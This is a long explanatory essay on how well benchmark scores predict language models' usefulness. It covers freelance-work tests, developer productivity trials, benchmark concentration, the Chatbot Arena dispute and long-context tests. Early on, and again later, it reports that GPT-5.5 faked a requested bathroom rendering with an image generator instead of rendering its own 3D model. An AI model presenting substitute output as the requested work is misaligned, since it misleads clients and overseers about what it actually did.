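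The Center also built an LLM judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. One project asked for images of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering its crude 3D model. Spotting this substitution requires examining the 3D file, which current agents do badly. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (ρ = 0.90), so it works better for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can take over.

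Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

In autumn 2025, the best model matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent matched them on one in forty freelance projects. Both tests compare finished work with a professional's, but they use different kinds of work and different standards for a complete delivery. Those differences account for the large gap, so a buyer can't use either percentage to estimate how much of an unrelated job a model can do.

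### When imperfect work saves time

An automation rate of 15.8% may sound useless, but whether such a model saves time depends on how quickly someone can check its work. Suppose a person needs H hours to do a job alone and R hours to instruct the model and check the result. The model succeeds with probability p, and the person throws away failed attempts and starts again. The expected time is

R + (1 − p)H

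which is less than H only if p is greater than R/H. If instructing and checking take a tenth of the time the job would, a success rate of 2.5% makes the work 7.5% slower on average, and a rate of 15.8% makes it about 6% faster. A failed attempt that someone can repair is worth more than this formula allows, while an error that the checker misses can cost far more.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

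METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this kind of effect directly in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in mature projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI speeds up programming, but many used artificial tasks.

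The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial shows that tools with impressive benchmark results slowed down one group of skilled developers. It doesn't compare models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher GPQA score would have helped more. The developers already knew their code very well, which left less for a model to add, and the tools date from the first half of 2025.

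METR repeated the experiment and published an update in February 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, METR found only a weak effect among newly recruited developers and called this "very weak evidence" because of selection effects. For example, developers who benefit most from AI may refuse to join a study that makes them work without it, in which case the results would understate the benefit. The update doesn't establish how much newer tools help.

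Larger datasets cover more people but lack random assignment. *Vibe Coding* describes records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more than before, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. A company that counted only finished code changes would see a gain and miss the extra review work.

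Economic results may have lagged behind benchmark scores for a similar reason. Hong and colleagues argue that a score of 65% changes little because an employee still has to find and fix every mistake, but that an employer can hand over a task completely once a model reaches the full standard. Scores could therefore rise steadily for a long time with little economic effect before a sudden one.

### Across generations and between current rivals

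If the claim that headline scores predict usefulness means that newer models with much higher scores are more useful than older ones, the evidence mostly supports it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models' GDPval results improved roughly linearly over time, while scores on academic benchmarks were also rising. Claude's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.2% with Opus 4.6 to 15.8% with Fable 5. Llama 2 models with higher benchmark scores also got better ratings from people. None of this shows that the abilities behind a high GPQA score cause the improvement, but someone replacing a two-year-old model doesn't need to know the cause.

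Headline scores are a poor measure of how much models have improved. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by only about three points between 2025 and autumn 2026, because the test was nearly saturated. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year, partly because of a better setup.

The claim could also mean that, of two models available today, the one with the higher score will be more useful. The evidence doesn't support this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied on the ECI but differed greatly on Epoch's work. The ECI combines many benchmarks, so a single multiple-choice test is unlikely to predict such differences better. Close rivals' scores also span a narrow range, which makes a weak relationship between score and usefulness likely. The evidence covers so few pairs of rivals and so few tasks that the true relationship could be weak or just hard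 to detect.

Tests of professional work don't reliably rank current rivals either. GDPx and Epoch's test rank the same two models in opposite order. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, which covers 122 tasks from 55 industries, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9% and Hunyuan Hy4 sixth with 41%, a difference of six tasks. Carbon came fifth on GDPx. Some of these disagreements are noise, and some are probably because different models suit different work.

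### Whether the gap comes from missing ability

Defenders of benchmark scores can reply that models have the ability to do real work, but that tests of such work withhold the tools and information the models need. A new employee would also do badly without the company's files or an explanation of what the client wants. Good evidence supports part of this reply. Patwardhan and colleagues improved results on GDPval by giving models more context, more reasoning effort and better supporting software. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic improved the models' freelance work.

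Grading can also make the gap look larger. If a model meets 82% of Epoch's requirements on average but doesn't meet the full standard on any task, it scores 82% when graded on the average share of requirements met and zero when graded on the share of tasks that meet the full standard. GDPx counts a refusal as a failure even if the model could have done the task. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as part of "a new standard for professional work", which is compatible with Epoch's 65% if OpenAI and Epoch have different work and standards in mind.

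But some failures happened when the tools were available. GPT-5.5 had 3D software when it faked the bathroom picture. Fable 5 had a full computer and up to a day for each freelance project, and still fell short on 84% of them. GPT-6 Astra failed to identify its own output limit as the cause of the missing answers, although it had all the information it needed. These look like failures of judgement, which more tools alone are unlikely to fix.

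Missing context is also a weak explanation for a gap between two models that received the same tasks. The model that handles incomplete briefs better is more useful to anyone who writes them. A buyer who can supply more information should test the models with it, since the gap may shrink. Extra information doesn't always help enough, though. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's house style for graphics, and the model still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

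## How evaluation came to concentrate on a few tests

Tests of whole projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, are slow and expensive to run, while a program can grade GPQA at almost no cost. Critics say that pressures like this have narrowed evaluation. Their complaint contains three separate claims:

- Researchers and developers use fewer benchmarks.
- Those benchmarks test fewer kinds of ability.
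- Fewer institutions decide which benchmarks count.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, forty programming tests would be many benchmarks but would measure only one kind of ability, and a single company could publish a suite that measures ten kinds.

### Concentration in research up to 2020

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured the first and third kinds of narrowing in machine-learning research using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and the datasets that appear in them. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

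For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and x̄ is the average over n datasets, then

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

where the sum runs over every pair of datasets, counted in both directions. The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose researchers use one dataset 28 times and three others 4 times each. The differences add up to 144, the denominator is 240, and G is 0.6.

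That was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was clearly weaker in language processing, the field that produced chatbots, where even its direction depended on the details of the statistical model. In the median language task, papers used a dataset made for another task 27% of the time, compared with 58% across all tasks.

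Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Some of this concentration is expected, because large datasets are expensive to build and may need data that few organisations have, such as medical records.

These results support the first and third claims for machine learning as a whole up to 2020, but support the first only weakly for language research. They are not evidence for or against the second claim, because a count of datasets doesn't show what they test. The results also include datasets that researchers used for training, and they end just as MMLU appeared.

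### Why no benchmark can stand for general ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating any benchmark as a measure of general ability, however many tasks it contains. They compare such a benchmark to the museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, claims to hold everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

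Their main examples are GLUE, the language benchmark that models had mastered before MMLU appeared, and ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. The remaining tasks were all in English and involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. ImageNet took its categories from a database of English words built for another purpose. In one analysis, 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

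A poll of a thousand voters can represent a whole electorate because the pollster knows who the voters are and can choose among them at random. Nobody has a list of all language tasks to draw from, so adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't make it representative. MMLU has the same problem, since students collected its questions from what they could find free online.

Averaging scores also treats a point gained on one task as equal in value to a point gained on another, even when the tasks require different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

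This argument is about what tests contain, and it doesn't settle whether scores can predict results on other tasks. Correlations between benchmarks show that they often can across a wide range of models. But a developer who calls a high score evidence of general ability is relying on those correlations, which can weaken once developers optimize for the test.

### Why the same tests stay in use

A score on a new test means little until there are scores from other models to compare it with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, 70.7% for the best outside language model given a few examples, and 75.2% for the best model with benchmark-specific tuning. OpenAI could make this comparison because other developers had also used MMLU. GPT-4's score then gave the next developer another reason to use MMLU, even if a better test had since appeared.

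Evaluation also concentrates on a few tests because they are easy to grade. OpenAI also hired people to compare replies from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 user prompts, and the raters preferred GPT-4's reply on 70.2% of them. That test is closer to what people use a chatbot for, but a rival would have had to hire its own raters to get a comparable number, whereas anyone could run MMLU again with a short program.

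Familiar tests also attract press coverage. In the week of GPT-4's release, *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023) reported its results on exams that readers knew from their own lives. Companies use scores in marketing too. Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft's 2021 statement that beating humans on SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI". Investors probably see the same scores, but any effect on investment is much harder to document than press coverage.

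Developers decide which results to publish and which to put first. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* opens its discussion of performance with a leaderboard rating, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and GPQA Diamond, although the full table has 20 benchmarks. Developers do publish some unflattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 57.2% for Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. But readers can't see the tests that a developer ran and left out.

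Once a developer knows which scores it will publish, it has a reason to train for them. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set. GSM8K provides separate questions for training and testing, so this was not contamination. But it makes GPT-4's score of 92.0% weaker evidence that the model can solve word problems written in an unfamiliar style.

### Goodhart's law and Chatbot Arena

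When a benchmark score becomes a target, it can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to indicate. The economist Charles Goodhart observed more generally that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording is too strong for benchmarks, because a score can stay partly informative even when people are trying to raise it.

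This can happen through training or through selection, and both feature in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The paper found that developers could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

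Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the higher of two ratings will be 0.56σ too high, the highest of ten 1.54σ and the highest of 27 about 2σ. If σ is ten points, choosing the highest rating from 27 identical versions adds about 20 points.

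Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the first gap was within the expected statistical error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the error. Their better argument is that the benefit fades as new users vote on the published model. They estimate that the benefit is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50% to 51.6%.

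The much larger gains in the study come from a simulation. The simulated gain is about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the study and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread between versions, so the simulation can't show how much real developers gained. Luck in selection therefore probably matters for close rankings but explains little of a large lead.

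Selection also picks up real differences between versions. The operators defend this, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". But a version chosen to please voters may not be the one customers get. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick reached second place in April 2025 and then disappointed users. Meta had apparently submitted a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The site, now called Arena, has a policy, updated in April 2026, that requires developers to confirm in writing that the version they test is the one they intend to release.

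The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew they could run them. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models.

The study and LMArena also report different shares of users' vote data going to open models, mostly because they count different models as open. The study estimates that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data. LMArena's figure of 40.9% also includes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The study estimates the share for those models separately at 29.7%, which brings its total to 38.6%.

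Access to the data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is an automated test with 500 prompts and an LLM judge. As LMArena points out, the result therefore doesn't show how the model would perform on the live leaderboard. But the same training did little to improve the model's results on other tasks, as Goodhart's law would predict.

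### Launch tables from 2023 to 2026

The benchmark results that developers publish with new models offer more recent evidence on whether evaluation has narrowed, as claimed. The table below groups the benchmarks from four launches by the ability they test. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 includes seven academic benchmarks, and its *GPT-4* announcement adds some image tests. For Claude 3, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* names GPQA, MMLU and the image test MMMU. DeepBenchmark lists nine more text benchmarks, but one of them, MMLU-Pro, did not exist when Claude 3 launched. *Anthropic introduces Claude 3 a new trio of multimodal models* mentions further tests of images and long inputs. The last two columns come from Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's results tables.

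| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 3 (2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge and science | MMLU, ARC Challenge | MMLU, GPQA, ARC Challenge | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Science, four life-science and health tests |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | GSM8K, MATH | AIME 2025, MathArena Apex | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
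| Reading, common sense, mixed reasoning | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, DROP | HellaSwag, DROP, BIG-Bench Hard | none | none |
| Languages other than English | translated MMLU | MGSM | MMMLU, Global PIQA | none |
| Abstract puzzles | none | none | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3 |
| Coding | HumanEval | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench Pro, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode (two versions), two others |
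| Computer use, tools and office work | none | none | τ²-bench, Vending-Bench 2 | Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0, AutomationBench, BrowseComp, three others |
| Images, video and documents | a few image tests | MMMU, AI2D, chart questions | MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU, CharXiv, OmniDocBench, ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-Pro, sheet-music reading |
| Very long inputs | none | needle in a haystack | MRCR v2 | MRCR v2 |
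| Cybersecurity | none | none | none | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, three others |

The table leaves out tests of factual accuracy and safety, an index that mixes several abilities, and the 34 exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4, from the bar exam to sommelier tests.

The number of benchmarks reported at model launches has grown. Google DeepMind listed 20 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came first on all but one. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have 40 rows. Epoch AI describes such large tables as common by late 2025. Four launches from three developers are too few to establish a general trend, but the two from OpenAI can be compared directly and show the same growth.

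The range of abilities tested has widened too, with a strong shift towards coding and agentic work. HumanEval was the only programming test among GPT-4's seven academic benchmarks, whereas 21 of the 40 rows in the Astra tables cover computer use, professional work, coding or cybersecurity. Simple tests of reading and common sense have disappeared. So have tests in other languages, which OpenAI featured prominently for GPT-4, apart from the multilingual version of MMLU that Google DeepMind used. That is the only version of MMLU still reported, while GPQA has appeared in every launch since Claude 3.

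A larger table of results doesn't always let a buyer make more comparisons. In the Astra tables, 13 of the 40 rows have no score for any model from another developer, and only seven have scores for all six models compared. Four of those seven are coding tests, and the others are GPQA Diamond, a health test and the Artificial Analysis index. GPQA Diamond is therefore still one of the few results available for all six models, although their scores on it span only 3.4 points.

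No launch table includes a test designed to check whether a model meets the explicit requirements in a request. Google DeepMind praises Gemini 3's "exceptional instruction following" on its page but lists no benchmark for it. The long-input tests mainly involve finding particular passages, so they show little about whether a model can combine information from many places. No table includes a measure of whether a model saves its users time.

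Developers have given factual accuracy uneven attention. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods, and Google DeepMind used two public tests for Gemini 3. For Astra, OpenAI lists only an in-house hallucination test, on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. Those rates match OpenAI's statement that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, so the test seems to concern what the model says about itself rather than its knowledge of the world.

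The evidence on the third claim is mixed. At least nine of the 40 Astra rows are OpenAI's own in-house tests, which outsiders can't easily check. But independent testers also have influence. OpenAI included the Artificial Analysis index even though Astra came fourth on it. When that firm dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests from an earlier version, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports, it changed what a widely quoted number measured. Nobody seems to have repeated Koch and colleagues' count for the benchmarks in current launches, so it is unclear whether control has become more concentrated since 2020.

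### What shared tests made possible

Before shared tests, researchers often could not tell whose method was better. According to Raji and colleagues, few developers of face recognition before 1993 reported results on the same photographs, so nobody could compare their algorithms properly. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation had adopted a common format in the 1980s, with public training data, a fixed task and a neutral scorer. Those who had been getting results about twice a year could then evaluate an experiment every hour.

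Koch and colleagues say that shared datasets let smaller groups take part, because richer institutions pay to build them. They also consider some concentration necessary because researchers learn how useful a benchmark is by using it heavily. A new test that only one team has run may have undiscovered faults.

Shared tests can also reveal a weakness in a model with a good general reputation. In Google DeepMind's table, GPT-5.1 is less than four points behind Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a computer screen, GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.7%. The second result would have been far more informative for a company that wanted to automate desktop work.

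This defence is a reason to have common tests, but not to prefer MMLU or GPQA over newer ones. Replacing a saturated test makes it harder to compare new models with older ones until someone runs the older models on the new test. Having no shared test is worse for a buyer. Astra scored 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, one of the life-science tests in OpenAI's tables, but a biology company can't tell from that score whether a Claude or Gemini model would have done better.

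## Long-context retrieval and reasoning

A language model's context is the text it uses to write a reply, including the user's request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a context window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that *Great Expectations* takes about 245,000 tokens and *War and Peace* about 753,000, so either novel would fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window but not in Claude Opus 4.5's. A model can usually write fewer tokens than it can take in. Claude Fable 5, for example, accepts a million tokens but writes at most 128,000, according to Anthropic's *Claude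 Fable 5* page.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model that accepts a long input doesn't necessarily use it well. The model also needs long-context retrieval (finding stated information in a very long input) and long-context reasoning (combining information from many places to reach an answer that no single passage states). If a user uploads a lease with ten years of amendments, finding the date of the third amendment is retrieval, while working out the current rent is reasoning, because the model must apply every later change to the original figure in the order the changes took effect.

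A GPQA question can't test long-context retrieval or reasoning because it is only about a paragraph long. At 300 tokens, it would fill 0.03% of a million-token window. Every current model accepts an input that short, and the question has no irrelevant text to search through and states its facts next to each other.

### Finding planted text

The simplest long-context test is called needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. In the original 2023 version, Greg Kamradt hid a sentence in Paul Graham's essays saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Testers vary the length of the text and the position of the sentence. Some early long-context models failed this test, even though the question repeats words from the hidden sentence, which makes the sentence easier to find.

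RULER, published in 2024, has 13 tasks. Eight are variants of the needle test, some with several needles. In the variable-tracking task, one line might set X1 to 12345, another line thousands of words later might set X2 to X1, and a third might set X3 to X2. The model has to list every variable with the value 12345. In other tasks, it has to find the most common words or answer questions using facts from more than one passage. GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 65.5% of the required answers in Belcak and colleagues' tests with inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens.

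Finding many items is much harder than finding one, because small error rates compound. Counting-Stars, a similar test, scatters 32 marked numbers through a text and asks for all of them. A model that finds each number with 99.3% probability, independently of the others, would find all 32 about 80% of the time (0.993³²). GPT-5.6 Sol had an average score of 99.3% and got the complete list right 77% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 98.5%, for which the same calculation gives 62%, and got the complete list right 65% of the time.

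NoLiMa, published in 2025, removes the wording shared by the question and the hidden sentence. The hidden sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to recognise the relevant sentence. *General Decision Models* (2026) used a multiple-choice version and found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate as inputs grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, less than 2% of a million-token window.

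MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem about tapirs, and gets a different response each time. The model then has to reproduce a particular one, such as the sixth poem. Searching for "tapirs" finds every poem, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

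Scores on this test have risen quickly. The Decoder reported that, with a million tokens of input, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. On the version with eight matching requests and inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, OpenAI lists 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing problems with long inputs. That seems right for this kind of retrieval, at least for Astra.

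### Combining information across the input

GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between nodes with meaningless names. In its breadth-first search task, the model gets a starting node and has to follow the links outward for a given number of steps. If the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→F, the nodes exactly two steps from A are D and E. In a real test item, the links are scattered among thousands of others, and a model that misses one also misses the nodes reached through it.

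The score is usually F1, which combines the share of the listed nodes that are correct with the share of the correct nodes that are listed. If the right answer has four nodes and a model lists four, three of them correct, it scores 0.75.

In another GraphWalks task, the model only has to list a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. This is closer to retrieval, because the model has to find every line that mentions the node as a target but doesn't have to follow a chain. Agentpedia reports that with a million tokens of input, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this task but 79.4 on breadth-first search, where it had to follow several links in a row.

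AA-LCR, developed by Artificial Analysis, has 100 human-written questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports, legal documents and government consultations. The average input is about 100,000 tokens. One question asks for a ranking of industries by consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. Its four documents total about 404,000 characters. One of them mentions 12 notices and undertakings in the airline industry, 4 in accommodation and 10 for a single broadcasting firm. The model has to find the counts, check what they cover and apply the exclusion.

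GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on AA-LCR and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65%, with the documents included in the prompt. Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected errors and ambiguities in the test's answer keys in September, so some of the mistakes counted against models before then were due to the answer keys. It dropped the test from its main index a month later.

Newer tests focus on information that changes. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a test from the research institute Ai2 of whether models can keep track of people and objects through a long document. If a mystery novel mentions that John gave Mary the knife just before the murder, the reader has to register that Mary now has it. A model that retrieves an earlier passage about John's knife has found information that was true earlier in the story but is now out of date.

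### How accuracy falls as inputs grow

Recent models from three developers score lower on the same test when the input is longer:

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR v2 | 77% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% (1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2 | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2 | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
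| GPT-5.4 | GraphWalks search | 93% (under 128,000) | 21.4% (256,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks search | 85.9% (256,000) | 68.1% (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks search | 91.1% (256,000) | 79.4% (1 million) |

The Gemini scores are Google's own, as quoted by Research & Development World. GPT-5.4's score on shorter inputs comes from AI Stats, a site that collects published results.

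The drops in GraphWalks scores overstate the effect of length, because a longer input also contains a larger graph with more links to follow. The MRCR results are better evidence of that effect, because OpenAI's two length bands both use eight matching requests and differ mainly in the amount of surrounding conversation.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length more strictly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval and inserted irrelevant text between the necessary information at the start and the question at the end. They also asked each model to recite the information and the question word for word, to check whether it could still find them.

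Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly both at their original length and when filler stretched them to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2% at the longer length. In another example, the filler was 25,000 blank spaces, and the problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46. The model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't find x3.

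Results varied among the larger models of the time. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K but only 1 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6 on GSM8K. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on MMLU, far more than it lost on the other tasks, so that drop may be a formatting failure. The experiment shows that length alone can reduce accuracy, but not that it always does.

A possible explanation is that models reason less when the input is longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same problems with and without irrelevant text. A few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer additions cut it by half. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. A model tested only on easy questions about a long document might therefore seem unaffected by the length.

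Accuracy also depends on where the information is in the input. *General Decision Models* located the sentence that answered each question in BABILong, a test that hides short facts in the text of books. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the input. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in older models, so it has lasted through several generations.

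Some of the decline comes from how much a model has to track. In an experiment in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), inputs stayed the same length while the number of changing values grew. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost 100% of the time with two values and less than 5% of the time with 46. A document of moderate length can therefore be harder than a very long one if it contains many similar figures that change.

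### GDP.pdf

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test by the data company Surge AI that is closer to office work. Professionals in ten fields, including law, construction and insurance, wrote questions about the kinds of PDFs they use at work. The 100 tasks average about 46 pages and 13 grading criteria each. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

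One task is to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The dates are in a table several pages long, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the top five. Most models missed the footnote and gave the wrong list. Another task is to determine whether an insurance policy covers a collision with someone who lives full-time in a recreational vehicle. The models correctly identified the driver at fault but missed the exclusions later in the policy, which rule out coverage.

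In Artificial Analysis' September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 26.2%, even though Fable 5.1 led the firm's overall index. Each model received the full text of every page plus page images, had no tools, and attempted each task five times.

Requiring every criterion makes the scores look low. If a model met each of 12.75 criteria independently with probability p, it would complete a task with probability p^12.75. Scores of 33.2% and 26.2% would then correspond to meeting about 92% and 90% of the criteria. Real criteria aren't independent and their number varies, but the calculation shows how a small difference in the share of criteria met can become a seven-point gap. With only 100 tasks, that gap could also be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is up to 6.4 points if the two models' results are treated as independent.

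Garre and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, keeping a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it. A score of 33% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails two-thirds of ordinary document work. The questions are public, so they could end up in models' training data.

GDP.pdf isn't purely a test of long context either. At 500 words a page, 46 pages are about 30,000 tokens, far fewer than current models' context windows can hold. Garre and colleagues found that length predicted difficulty poorly, and some of the hardest tasks were one-line questions about a single table or chart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the test under multimodal tasks, which involve images as well as text. A model could get a low score as easily by misreading a floor plan as by losing track of a clause.

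### Models with similar GPQA scores

Models that are nearly level on GPQA Diamond can be far apart on tests with long inputs:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Long-input test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.5% | GraphWalks search, 256,000–1 million tokens | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | same | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | same | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | MRCR v2, 512,000–1 million tokens | 96.3% |
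| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | same | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | GDP.pdf, Surge AI's July results | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | same | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | same | 29.8% |

The GraphWalks scores, the GPQA scores beside them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's GPQA score come from *Section 6*, an online copy of Anthropic's results. The other GPQA scores are from OpenAI.

GPT-5.4 was 1.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but scored little more than half as much on GraphWalks. On GDP.pdf, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 13 points behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Those gaps are more than twice their standard errors, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain them. But the way the questions were selected may have contributed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than the benchmark and could have been among the models whose mistakes were used to choose the questions.

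Long-context ability can fall while other abilities improve. According to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, vision and instruction following but worse at finding several specified items in a long input. A buyer who upgraded for its coding scores could have ended up with a worse tool for searching contracts.

These are selected cases, so they don't establish how often GPQA scores are misleading. In the September GDP.pdf results, the top three models were in the same order as on GPQA Diamond, although that would happen by chance one time in six. Still, the cases show that a buyer who needs to process very long inputs can't safely skip testing models on them.

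### How quickly GraphWalks scores rose

GraphWalks clearly separated the leading models for only a few months. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and by May Claude Mythos Preview's jump to 80% had led Epoch AI to suggest that tests of how many threads a model can follow without tools might soon stop being useful.

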